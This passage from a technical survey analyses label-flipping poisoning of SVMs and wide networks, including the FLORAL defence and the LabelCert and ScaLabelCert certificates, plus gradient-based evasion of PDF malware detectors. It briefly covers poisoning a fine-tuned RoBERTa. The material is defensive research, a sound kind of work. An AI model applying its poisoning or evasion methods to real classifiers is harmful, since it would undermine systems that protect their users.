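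4. Since z may violate the constraints of the dual problem, replace it with the nearest vector that satisfies them. The new αᵢ is zᵢ − μỹᵢ, cut off at 0 and C, with μ chosen so that Σ αᵢỹᵢ = 0.

The flips don't accumulate, because each round starts again from the labels in the training data. Bal and colleagues set B = 2m, so each round flips half of the highest-ranked points. They ran 500 rounds on their smaller datasets and 1,000 on the largest.

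This example runs one round of FLORAL on the four points, starting from the clean SVM, with B = 2, m = 1 and η = 0.0005, one of the step sizes from the paper's experiments. The two highest-ranked points are −1 and 1, and we assume FLORAL picks −1.

| Point | Label in the data | Label this round | α before | After the gradient step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | − | − | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.334 |
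| −1 | − | + | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.167 |
| 1 | + | + | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.167 |
| 2 | + | + | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |

The projection causes nearly all of the change. With the point −1 now labelled positive, almost all the weight is on the positive side, but the constraint Σ αᵢỹᵢ = 0 requires equal weight on both sides. The only negative point left is −2, so its weight rises from zero to the largest in the set. In the next round it will be one of the two candidates for a flip. FLORAL's ranking begins with the inner points, whose flips do little harm, but it can reach the more dangerous outer ones because the weights shift. In a larger dataset, many points share the correction, so each point's weight changes less.

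FLORAL's flips expose the SVM to false labels before any attacker does, if the training data are clean. If the data are already poisoned, the flips may also undo some of the attacker's. A false label often has a large dual variable because it is hard for the SVM to fit, and flipping it again restores the true label. On a synthetic dataset, Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL recovered 25–35% of the poisoned labels, but they don't report what share of the true labels it falsified.

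### Why FLORAL doesn't use a minimax game

Adversarial training is usually set up as a minimax game, in which the attacker picks the change that most increases the model's loss and the defender picks the model that minimises this worst-case loss. Bal and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this approach for label flips.

The hinge loss is only a substitute for the error, so an attacker who maximises it may cause few mistakes. In the four-point example, flipping the labels of the points at −1 and 1 together raised the attacker's objective from 0.5 to 10.125 without causing any errors. FLORAL's simulated attacker also maximises a substitute, the total dual weight of the points he flips. With two flips on the clean four-point SVM, he would choose this same harmless pair.

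Bal and colleagues also argue that a minimax defence would train the SVM against the wrong flips. An attacker who maximises the hinge loss of a fixed SVM always flips the points furthest on the correct side of the boundary, and they consider such flips less effective than flips of support vectors. Their experiments don't fit this argument very well. In their main test on synthetic data, the attacker flips the points furthest from a linear boundary, and the damage is severe.

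The practical reason is more convincing. An attacker who tried to shrink the margin instead of raising the loss would have to search a huge number of label sets in every round. Ranking the dual variables requires only a sort, since the SVM has already computed them.

FLORAL treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The model moves first by revealing its dual variables, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping labels. The game isn't zero-sum because the two sides optimise different quantities. A real attacker moves first, flipping the labels before training starts.

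### What the stability theorem promises

An equilibrium of this game is a set of dual variables α̂ that solves the SVM problem under the label flips the attacker makes in response to α̂. Bal and colleagues state that such an equilibrium is locally stable, meaning that if FLORAL starts close enough to α̂ and takes small enough steps, it stays close and converges to α̂. The reasoning is that the ranking of the points doesn't change near α̂, so the attacker keeps flipping the same labels, and training an SVM on fixed labels is a convex problem.

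The printed proof has a gap. It measures distance by the largest difference in any single dual variable, and it needs the matrix I − ηQ̃ to reduce this distance. For an RBF kernel and a small η, the absolute values in row i of this matrix add up to

1 − η + η Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

This is below 1 only if a point's similarities to all the other points add up to less than 1. With 500 points crowded into a small area, that condition will fail for most of them, however small η is. The argument does work with ordinary Euclidean distance, at least for an RBF kernel and distinct training points. A small gradient step then brings any two vectors closer together, and the projection cannot move them apart again.

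Even with this repair, the theorem covers a simpler algorithm than FLORAL. It assumes that the attacker always flips the m highest-ranked points, whereas FLORAL picks m of the top B at random. FLORAL's labels can therefore keep changing no matter how close it gets to α̂. The theorem also assumes that no ties in the ranking make the choice of flips ambiguous. But every error support vector has α = C, so such a tie occurs whenever more than m points reach that limit.

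An equilibrium without ties may not exist. On the four points with C = 10 and one flip per round, flipping −2 produces an SVM in which −1 has the largest dual variable, so the attacker would switch to −1. Flipping −1 instead leaves −2 and −1 tied at α = 2. The same happens on the positive side. Bal and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting point, but they further assume that the flips change α little compared with the gap in the ranking between the points the attacker flips and the rest.

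The theorem does not guarantee an accurate SVM, since FLORAL could converge to one that makes many mistakes. It also does not guarantee that the SVM will withstand any particular number of flips.

### Results on synthetic data

The main test used Moon, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents in two dimensions, with 500 training points. Bal and colleagues report both the peak accuracy during training and the accuracy at the end. The peak favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates, and a defender couldn't stop there without clean test labels to tell him when he had reached it. These are the final accuracies, for C = 10 and γ = 1, averaged over five runs:

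| Labels flipped (%) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 96.6 | 96.6 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary SVM | 96.8 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 71.7 |
| LN-SVM | 94.0 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 75.8 | 69.3 |
| Relabelling | 88.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| Curie | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| K-LID | 96.6 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 82.6 | 75.5 | 69.0 |
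| Neural network | 96.0 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Network trained against evasion | 96.4 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 65.5 |

FLORAL is almost as accurate as the ordinary SVM on clean data, and clearly more accurate when 15% or more of the training labels are flipped. With 25% flipped, it is 5.1 percentage points more accurate, but still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the test points. Its accuracy is higher with 15% of labels flipped than with 10%, so differences of about one point may well be noise.

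The ranking changes with other settings. At C = 100 and γ = 10, with 25% flips, Curie reached 74.4%, FLORAL 72.0% and the ordinary SVM 69.3%. At C = 10 and γ = 0.5, FLORAL reached 73.8% and the ordinary SVM 65.1%.

Some choices in the experiment may have favoured FLORAL. Bal and colleagues tried several values of m and reported the best for the main comparison. Small values worked best on clean data and larger ones on heavily poisoned data, so a defender choosing m would need some idea of how many labels were false. Bal and colleagues also helped the other defences by matching their settings to the true share of flips, but for relabelling this meant thresholds of 75–95%. Paudice and colleagues had used 50% and found that higher thresholds weakened the defence.

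This may explain why, at 15% and 20% flips, relabelling has exactly the same accuracy as the ordinary SVM, as if it had changed no labels. The 88.1% on clean data is also odd, because relabelling happens before training and doesn't depend on γ, yet at γ = 0.5 its accuracy on clean data was 95.2%, the same as the ordinary SVM's. The 88.1% is therefore weak evidence that relabelling harms clean data.

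Bal and colleagues trained the ordinary SVM with FLORAL's own algorithm, leaving out its label flips. In each round, the dual variable of a misclassified point rises by about the step size η times the point's hinge loss. Even at the largest step size, 0.0007, a point would need an average hinge loss of about 29 over the 500 rounds to reach the limit of C = 10, and the step size shrank during training. The SVM therefore probably stopped well short of the solution that standard software would have found. At 25% flips, its accuracy peaked at 75.3% before falling to 71.7%, so training it fully might have made it worse. FLORAL's true lead would then be larger.

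### Does training against evasion help?

The last row of the table shows a neural network trained with the usual defence against evasion. For each training input, the defender finds a small change that raises the loss, and trains the network on the altered input with its label unchanged. With 15% of the labels flipped, this raised the network's accuracy from 82.6% to 87.1%. With 20% flipped, it raised accuracy from 78.7% to 85.3%, which is 1.2 points below FLORAL. At 10% and 25% it made almost no difference.

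The results elsewhere are just as mixed. Training against evasion raised accuracy from 81.6% to 89.5% when alfa flipped 10% of the Moon labels. But it lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 89.4% on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7 when FLORAL's ranking rule was used to flip 10% of the labels.

There is little reason to expect training against evasion to protect consistently against label flips. It trains the network to predict each training input's label throughout a small region around that input, so it reinforces the error when the label is wrong. It may sometimes help by smoothing the decision boundary, which reduces the effect of isolated false labels.

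The test wasn't very strong, though. Bal and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is only 0.6% of the range of coordinates in Moon (−2.5 to 2.5). Larger changes might have had a clearer effect, good or bad.

### Film reviews and the head start

Bal and colleagues also trained FLORAL on 20,000 film reviews from IMDB to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and tested it on a separate set of 25,000. They compared it with RoBERTa, a language model derived from BERT, which they fine-tuned on the poisoned labels. The SVMs didn't read the reviews directly. They received embeddings from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which represent each review as a list of 768 numbers. The final accuracies were as follows:

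| Labels flipped (%) | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.13 | 91.13 | 91.10 |
| 10 | 90.39 | 90.39 | 90.31 |
| 25 | 88.96 | 88.86 | 86.12 |
| 30 | 88.01 | 87.92 | 83.57 |
| 35 | 87.13 | 86.60 | 80.53 |
| 40 | 86.36 | 85.84 | 77.17 |

At 40% flips, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points, but the ordinary SVM beats RoBERTa by 8.7, so only about half a point of FLORAL's lead comes from adversarial training. That figure is uncertain because the paper reports a peak accuracy of 85.74% for the ordinary SVM, which is below the SVM's final accuracy. Three of the other defences, K-LID, Curie and LN-SVM, also ended between 85.1% and 86.0%. Relabelling, which used 1,000 neighbours, fell to 70.6%.

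Bal and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa on the clean labels to decide which labels to flip. They seem to have taken the SVMs' embeddings from this copy too, though they never say so outright. If they did, the embeddings already contained information from the true labels, and reviews with the same true label probably lay close together before the SVMs were trained on any false labels. That would help explain how an ordinary SVM could get 86% of the reviews right after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

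A defender with poisoned labels could not produce such embeddings, because doing so requires the clean labels. The comparison with RoBERTa would then be unfair to RoBERTa. The comparisons among the SVMs would still be fair, because they all used the same embeddings, but in those comparisons FLORAL gains half a point or less over the ordinary SVM.

### Tests against other attacks

Bal and colleagues also tried alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA, none of which they designed themselves. These are the final accuracies with 25% of the labels flipped:

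| Attack and data | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | LN-SVM | Relabelling | Curie | K-LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa, Moon | 76.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| alfa-tilt, Moon | 82.4 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 70.8 |
| LFA, Moon | 90.3 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| alfa-tilt, MNIST | 78.8 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 52.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 |
| FLORAL's ranking rule, MNIST | 83.0 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.5 | 82.2 | 71.2 |

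FLORAL was the best of these defences in four of the five rows and nearly tied for best in the other. Its advantage over the ordinary SVM ranged from 1.3 points against alfa to 10.2 points against alfa-tilt on Moon. In the last row, the attack chose flips by the same rule that FLORAL had trained against.

With fewer flips, the simpler defences were sometimes better. When alfa flipped 10% of the Moon labels, relabelling reached 95.4% accuracy, FLORAL 90.2% and the ordinary SVM 89.3%. But relabelling was the least reliable defence. Under alfa-tilt on MNIST, its accuracy fell from 97.8% with 10% flips to 52.6% with 25%, far below an SVM with no defence, probably because false labels outnumbered true ones in some regions.

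None of these attacks was tailored to FLORAL. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may do less well under other attacks, and LN-SVM's failure on the four points showed how much an attacker can gain by knowing the defence. An attacker could look for FLORAL's weaknesses by running LFA with FLORAL as the training method. For 125 flips among the 500 Moon points, this would take 54,750 runs of FLORAL, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a dataset this small.

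## Certificates: proving how many flips a prediction survives

A certificate proves that no set of up to r label flips would change a given prediction. The largest r for which this holds is the prediction's certified radius. If an attack succeeds with 12 flips, the radius is at most 11, but a failed attack doesn't bound the radius. An exact certificate gives the radius, and an incomplete one gives a safe number of flips that may be lower than the radius.

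The defender can compute a certificate without clean labels. If he proves that a prediction survives any 10 flips, and at most 10 of his labels are false, then training on the true labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose prediction is correct and certified at a given number of flips.

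### Voting over noisy labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method that others had developed against evasion. In the original method, the defender adds random noise to the input, classifies many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. The adapted version puts the noise in the training labels instead. Each label is flipped with probability q, a classifier trained on the result predicts the class of the test input, and the final prediction is the majority vote over all possible patterns of noise.

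If an attacker changes r labels, noisy versions of his labels still overlap heavily with noisy versions of the originals, so the vote can shift only so far. Let p be the share of the vote for the winning class. The prediction is safe against r flips if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

If the defender sets q = 0.1, a vote of 99% certifies no flips, and 99.9% certifies one. Raising q to 0.4 lets a 99% vote certify 19 flips, but models trained on labels that are wrong 40% of the time rarely produce such a one-sided vote.

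Estimating p by sampling would mean training many classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using regularised least squares, which scores a test input by a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. They then get a guaranteed lower bound on p from the Chernoff inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent random terms strays far from its average. Although the method starts from random noise, the final certificate involves no sampling and no chance of error.

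Sampling would not have worked for their best-known result anyway. That result is on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, with q set to 0.0001. Certifying 23 flips at that q requires the losing class's share of the vote to be smaller than one in 10¹⁸⁴, which is far too small to verify by sampling. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified at 23 flips for 81.3% of the test images. The researchers' own fairly simple attack could change more than 99% of the predictions of an undefended network, retrained only in its last layer, with 23 flips or fewer.

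On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset with 50,000 training images, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips. The formula is conservative, and a slower combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

These certificates apply to a smoothed least-squares classifier, so a defender with an ordinary SVM cannot use them. The classifier also needs features that the attacker hasn't influenced. Rosenfeld and colleagues learned their features without labels or from other data, because poisoned labels could damage the features before the smoothing starts.

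### LabelCert: replacing training with its conditions

In December 2024, Sabanayagam and colleagues published LabelCert, which they describe as the first certificate for kernel SVMs against label flips. It is exact, so it also finds the worst attack, which none of the heuristics from 2011 to 2015 was guaranteed to do.

Because SVM training is convex, a short list of conditions identifies its solutions completely. Let zᵢ be the labels after the attack and f(x) = Σ αⱼzⱼ k(x, xⱼ) the trained SVM, without the constant b. The dual variables are optimal exactly when, for every training point,

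zᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢαᵢ = 0 and vᵢ(C − αᵢ) = 0,

with uᵢ and vᵢ at least zero and αᵢ between 0 and C. Here uᵢ is the distance by which a reserve vector clears the margin, and vᵢ is the hinge loss of an error support vector. For a margin support vector, both are zero.

LabelCert adds these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, so that the labels and the SVM become unknowns in one problem instead of two nested ones. It then goes through three more steps to make everything linear:

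1. The product gᵢ = αᵢzᵢ appears in the score. Since zᵢ is either −1 or 1, four linear inequalities can replace it: −αᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ αᵢ and αᵢ − C(1 − zᵢ) ≤ gᵢ ≤ C(1 + zᵢ) − αᵢ. If zᵢ = 1, they leave only gᵢ = αᵢ, and if zᵢ = −1, only gᵢ = −αᵢ. The products zᵢgⱼ in the training conditions get the same treatment.
2. The condition uᵢαᵢ = 0 means that at least one of the two is zero. A yes-or-no variable selects which, and a second one does the same for vᵢ and C − αᵢ. This requires upper limits on uᵢ and vᵢ that don't exclude any real solution. Sabanayagam and colleagues prove that C Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| − 1 is such a limit for uᵢ.
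3. The budget becomes Σ (1 − yᵢzᵢ) ≤ 2L, where yᵢ are the original labels.

A solver then minimises Σ gᵢk(t, xᵢ), the score of the test input t, multiplied by −1 if the original prediction was negative. If the minimum is above zero, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. If it is below zero, the solution contains a set of flips that changes it. The answer is exact because none of the steps is an approximation. However, this requires solving a mixed-integer program like ROBUSTRANGE's, with three yes-or-no variables per training label instead of one.

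A certificate for an SVM without b can be wrong for the ordinary SVM. In the four-point example with C = 10, flipping the label of −2 made the ordinary SVM predict positive everywhere. Without b, the SVM is f(x) = wx, and any single flip lowers w from 1 to 0.5 but leaves every prediction unchanged. Flipping both −2 and 2 reverses the classifier, so every input except zero has a certified radius of exactly 1. A defender could add a constant to the kernel to restore a term like b, but training would then penalise it along with w.

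### From SVMs to very wide neural networks

LabelCert also applies to some neural networks, through the neural tangent kernel. A network's output f(x) depends on its weights θ, and the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output would change with each weight. The kernel compares the gradients at two inputs:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩],

where E is the average over the random weights with which training begins. If a training step adjusts the weights to raise the output at xⱼ, the output at xᵢ changes in proportion to this inner product. Two inputs are therefore similar if learning about one changes the prediction for the other.

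The wider the network, the less each weight has to move to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights don't change during training, and the network behaves like a linear model that uses those gradients as features. Training it with a soft-margin loss, which combines the hinge loss with a penalty on the squared weights of the last layer, gives the same classifier as an SVM with the neural tangent kernel and no bias term b. Any certificate for the SVM therefore also holds for the infinitely wide network.

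Real networks have finite width, so their outputs can differ from the SVM's. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound on this difference for a network whose narrowest layer has w units. With a probability that approaches 1 as w grows, the difference is at most a constant times ln w/√w. That ratio is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, but nobody has worked out the constant. A defender therefore cannot tell whether a network is wide enough for the certificate to hold, especially when the score is close to zero. A more detailed version of the bound has C in the denominator, so the guarantee also weakens as C shrinks.

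### One prediction or all of them

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert mainly on graph neural networks, which classify items such as scientific papers using both their contents and the links between them. All the results are for infinitely wide networks. Most of the datasets had only ten labelled items per class, so in a two-class problem each flip changed 5% of the 20 labels.

On Cora-MLb, a two-class set of 1,245 papers, the best network had a certified accuracy of 79.1% with one flip, compared with 22.7% for an MLP, a standard network that ignores the links between papers. With four flips, the certificate failed for every prediction of every graph network. On the six-class dataset Citeseer, with 120 labels, one flip reduced the certified accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN) from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips reduced it to zero.

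These figures allow the attacker to choose different flips for each test input. A collective certificate makes him choose one set of flips for all of them, and LabelCert computes the largest number of predictions that any such set can change. This table gives the percentage of predictions that survive, whether or not they are correct:

| Labels flipped, of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
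| GCN, Cora-MLb | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| MLP, Cora-MLb | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| GCN, political blogs | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |

With four label flips on Cora-MLb, an attacker can change any one of the GCN's predictions, but he cannot change more than about 56% of them at once. This collective bound is useful to the operator of a spam filter, who cares about how many predictions change in total. A loan applicant needs a certificate for his own prediction, because the collective bound doesn't identify which predictions survive.

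Between three and six flips, the GCN's figures barely fall. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on several datasets but did not determine the cause. The plateaus may occur because a few flips are enough to make the classifier assign every input to one class, as flipping −2 did to the ordinary SVM in the four-point example. That would change the predictions for about half the inputs. Changing the rest would require reversing the classifier, which takes many more flips. The GCN's figures of 42–44% fit this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

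Certifying a single prediction took from a few seconds to a few minutes on the two-class datasets, and up to 30 minutes on Citeseer. Collective certificates covering 50 test items from Cora-MLb took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days.

Trying every set of flips seems feasible for 20 labels in two classes, although Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are only 2²⁰ possible labellings, about a million, and training an SVM on each would take about 17 minutes at a thousand small SVMs per second. The results would show which test predictions can change at every budget, and would also answer the collective question. The mixed-integer program is more useful for somewhat larger problems such as Citeseer, where six flips already allow more than 10¹³ relabellings.

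### ScaLabelCert: when every label has a fixed weight

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues published a much faster method, ScaLabelCert, in April 2026, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. It uses the same SVM without b but requires a small C:

C Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1 for every training point i.

Under this condition, every dual variable equals C, whatever the labels are. The proof takes one line. When αᵢ increases, the dual objective changes at the rate

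Σⱼ zᵢzⱼαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1 ≤ C Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| − 1 ≤ 0.

Since training minimises this objective and increasing αᵢ never raises it, each αᵢ can increase to C. The left side of the last inequality is also LabelCert's upper limit on uᵢ, the distance by which a point clears the margin. When this limit is zero or less, no point can clear the margin, so an attacker has no reserve vectors to turn into support vectors.

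The proof depends on leaving out the bias term b. An SVM with b must satisfy Σ αᵢzᵢ = 0. If every αᵢ equals C, this requires equal numbers of positive and negative labels, which a single flip would make unequal.

The constant factor C doesn't affect the sign of the score, so we can drop it and write the score of a test input t as Σ zᵢk(t, xᵢ). This is the sum of the training labels, each weighted by its point's similarity to t. If the original prediction is negative, we multiply the score by −1 so that it starts out positive, and we write aᵢ for the contribution of label i. Flipping that label changes aᵢ to −aᵢ and lowers the score by 2aᵢ, regardless of what happens to the other labels. The attacker should therefore flip the labels with the largest contributions first.

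Suppose the contributions are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.10, so the score is 0.80.

| Labels flipped | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |

Two flips change the prediction. No single flip can, because the first lowered the score more than any other would and was not enough, so the certified radius is exactly 1. The attacker doesn't flip the label with the contribution of −0.10, because that would raise the score to 1.00. In general, the attacker needs flips whose contributions add up to more than half the score, and flipping the labels with the largest contributions first takes the fewest flips. Sorting n contributions takes about n log n steps, while the search in LabelCert may take exponentially many. With several classes, sorting still gives the exact radius once the method has compared the predicted class with each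 of the others.

Flips no longer interact as they do in the ordinary SVM, because training doesn't set any weights. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the resulting classifier amounts to a weighted nearest-neighbour rule.

How small C has to be depends on the kernel. The four points with a linear kernel need C ≤ 1/12, far below the value of 10 in the earlier examples. With an RBF kernel, 500 points and an average similarity of 0.5, C would have to be about 1/250 or less. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays competitive at such small values, but accept that these values may not give the best clean accuracy. A defender who tunes C for accuracy may well exceed the limit. They could still use LabelCert with few labels, but with thousands, neither method would give an exact certificate in a reasonable time.

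### Certificates for 50,000 images

ScaLabelCert handled the full training sets of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) and MNIST (60,000), whereas LabelCert is practical only for a few hundred labels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy remained non-trivial up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set. Each certificate covers a single prediction. Certifying many predictions together would be harder, because each test input has its own ranking of the labels and the attacker would need one set of flips that works for many rankings.

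The CIFAR-10 classifier is a neural network only in a loose sense. Its inputs are features from SimCLR, a network that others had trained on images without using labels. The infinitely wide network on top has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes a linear function of those features, and its tangent kernel is essentially the ordinary inner product. When all training points have equal votes, the classifier compares a test image with the average of each class. Each average covers 5,000 images, so a few hundred false labels don't move it far. The result is useful to anyone who already has good features, but it doesn't certify how the features were learned.

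### Ensembles trained on parts of the data

Before LabelCert, the main alternative to smoothing was to divide the data among many classifiers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) includes a version for label flips that learns features without labels, divides the training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The classifiers then vote. The division doesn't depend on the labels, so a false label affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

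Changing a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has 600 of 1,000 votes and the runner-up has 250, the prediction survives at least 174 flips, or 175 if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. With this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips, compared with 175 for smoothing. They also note that smoothing had clean accuracy below 60% on the full MNIST dataset.

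The calculation makes the worst-case assumption that a single false label can change any classifier's vote. That is plausible for a classifier trained on 50 images but much less so for one trained on 5,000. EnsembleCert, the other half of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' paper, replaces this assumption with the number of flips each classifier can withstand.

For example, suppose five classifiers vote 4 to 1 between two classes. An attacker has to change two votes. The older method assumes that one flip can change each vote, so it certifies the prediction against only one flip. If the four classifiers on the winning side need 3, 4, 6 and 8 flips to change their votes, the smallest successful attack takes 3 + 4 = 7 flips, so the prediction survives any 6 flips. With more than two classes, the attacker may also gain by moving a vote from the winner to a third class. Finding the combination that takes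 the fewest flips is then a form of the knapsack problem that dynamic programming can solve in polynomial time.

In one CIFAR-10 test with kernel regression, which replaces the hinge loss with a squared loss, the median certified radius among correctly classified images was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, a 26.5% improvement with a hundredth of the classifiers. On MNIST, the median radius was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The 26.5% improvement is relative to using more parts with the same type of classifier. Levine and Feizi had already reported a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 300 flips, with different classifiers.

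Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that one classifier trained on all the data often had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type. On MNIST images of 1 and 7, a single kernel regression kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips for which the best ensemble's was zero. Dividing the data helped when the individual classifiers were fragile. The certified radius grew with the number of parts when regularisation was very weak, but shrank when it was strong. A defender who can certify a classifier directly may therefore do better without dividing the data.

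On CIFAR-10, certifying an ensemble's prediction took from 5 seconds with 50 parts to just under 2 minutes with 500, and on MNIST it took from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes. For networks of finite width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use a looser method by Sosnin and colleagues, which tracks the range of weights that training could produce under any allowed attack. This method took so much computation that they tested it only on CIFAR-10, with a few parts and linear classifiers.

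## Evasion of the same classifiers at test time

A certificate against label flips does not protect against an attacker who alters the test input instead. Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed how to attack SVMs and neural networks this way in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Nelson and Laskov, who had worked with Biggio on the 2011 label-flipping attack, were also co-authors.

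Researchers already knew how to evade linear classifiers and some others that divide the inputs into two regions, one of them convex. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a chapter by the same group, notes that those methods did not cover neural networks or SVMs with non-linear kernels.

### Following the slope of the decision function

Suppose that a positive score means "malicious". The attacker has a malicious input x₀ that the SVM classifies correctly, and he looks for an altered version x that

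minimises f(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

The distance d measures how much the attacker has changed a sample, for example the number of words he has added to a message. Any score below zero gets through, but he aims for the lowest score he can reach, because the defender could stop an attack that scores just below zero by moving the threshold slightly.

He computes the gradient of f at the current x, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and returns to the nearest allowed point if he has gone too far. He repeats this until the score stops falling. For a linear SVM the gradient is w everywhere. For an RBF SVM, the downhill direction is

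−∇f(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (x − xᵢ).

Each malicious support vector pushes x away, and each legitimate one pulls x closer. Nearby support vectors have the most influence, and distant ones have hardly any.

The attacker can get stuck far from all the training points, where the gradient is close to zero and f(x) is close to the constant b. If b is positive, the SVM still classifies the input as malicious, and the gradient is too small to guide the attacker's next step.

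Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to legitimate inputs. The attacker now minimises

f(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples. The constant h sets how quickly the reward fades with distance, and λ sets how much it counts. They call this the mimicry term. It draws x towards regions where legitimate inputs are common and the SVM is more likely to give a negative score. The route is less direct, so the attacker may have to make more changes.

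### Handwritten digits and PDF malware

The first test used a linear SVM with C = 1, trained on 100 MNIST images to tell 3 from 7. The attacker started with a 3 and could change the grey levels of its 784 pixels by a total of 5,000, an average of about 6 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. Without mimicry, the SVM soon classified the image as a 7, although the image hardly looked like one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the SVM's score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

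The second test was closer to a real attack. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files and trained classifiers on half of them at a time. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can break the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts, by up to 50 in total.

The linear SVM detected almost none of the malicious files after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of C. The attacker kept adding the keyword that counted most towards "legitimate", usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum of 100, and then moved on to the next. Evading the RBF SVM took somewhat more additions. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 review, credits these experiments with the first evidence that attackers can evade non-linear malware detectors.

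The attacker didn't need the victim's training data. In a second version of the test, he collected 100 other files, submitted them to the classifier and trained a substitute on its outputs. Attacks developed on the substitute evaded the real classifier almost as often as attacks that used the real classifier's gradient.

The neural networks at first appeared much more robust than the SVMs, but the attack was failing because the slope it followed was close to zero. The network's output is g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is a weighted sum from the last layer, and the slope of g is g(1 − g) times the slope of h. At h = 10 that factor is about 0.00005, so a step hardly changes g and the attack stops. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and it then evaded the networks far more often. Following h instead of g might also have helped, though the slopes of the units inside the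 network can also approach zero.

These experiments are small. Biggio and colleagues compared the classifiers at thresholds that flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, or about one of the roughly 250 in a test set. They altered the keyword counts and argued that producing a matching PDF would be straightforward. But the linear SVM failed so completely that a slightly different threshold would probably not have helped.

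### How far a small change can move a linear score

A short calculation explains why the linear SVM was such an easy target. If the attacker adds δ to an input, the score changes by wᵀδ:

f(x + δ) = wᵀ(x + δ) + b = f(x) + wᵀδ.

To reach the boundary, the attacker needs a change δ with wᵀδ = −f(x). Since |wᵀδ| is at most ||w|| ||δ||, δ must have length at least |f(x)|/||w||. The attacker achieves this minimum by moving straight towards the boundary, with δ = −f(x)w/||w||².

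Now suppose that he may change every feature by at most ε, with no limit on the total. To lower the score, he subtracts ε from each feature with a positive weight and adds ε to each feature with a negative one. Feature j then lowers the score by ε|wⱼ|, and all the features together lower it by

ε Σ |wⱼ| = ε||w||₁.

An MNIST image has 784 features, each a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, then ||w||₁ = 784 × 0.02 = 15.68. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 can change the score by up to 0.002 per pixel, or 1.568 in total. A support vector on the margin has a score of 1 or −1, so the attacker can push it across the boundary.

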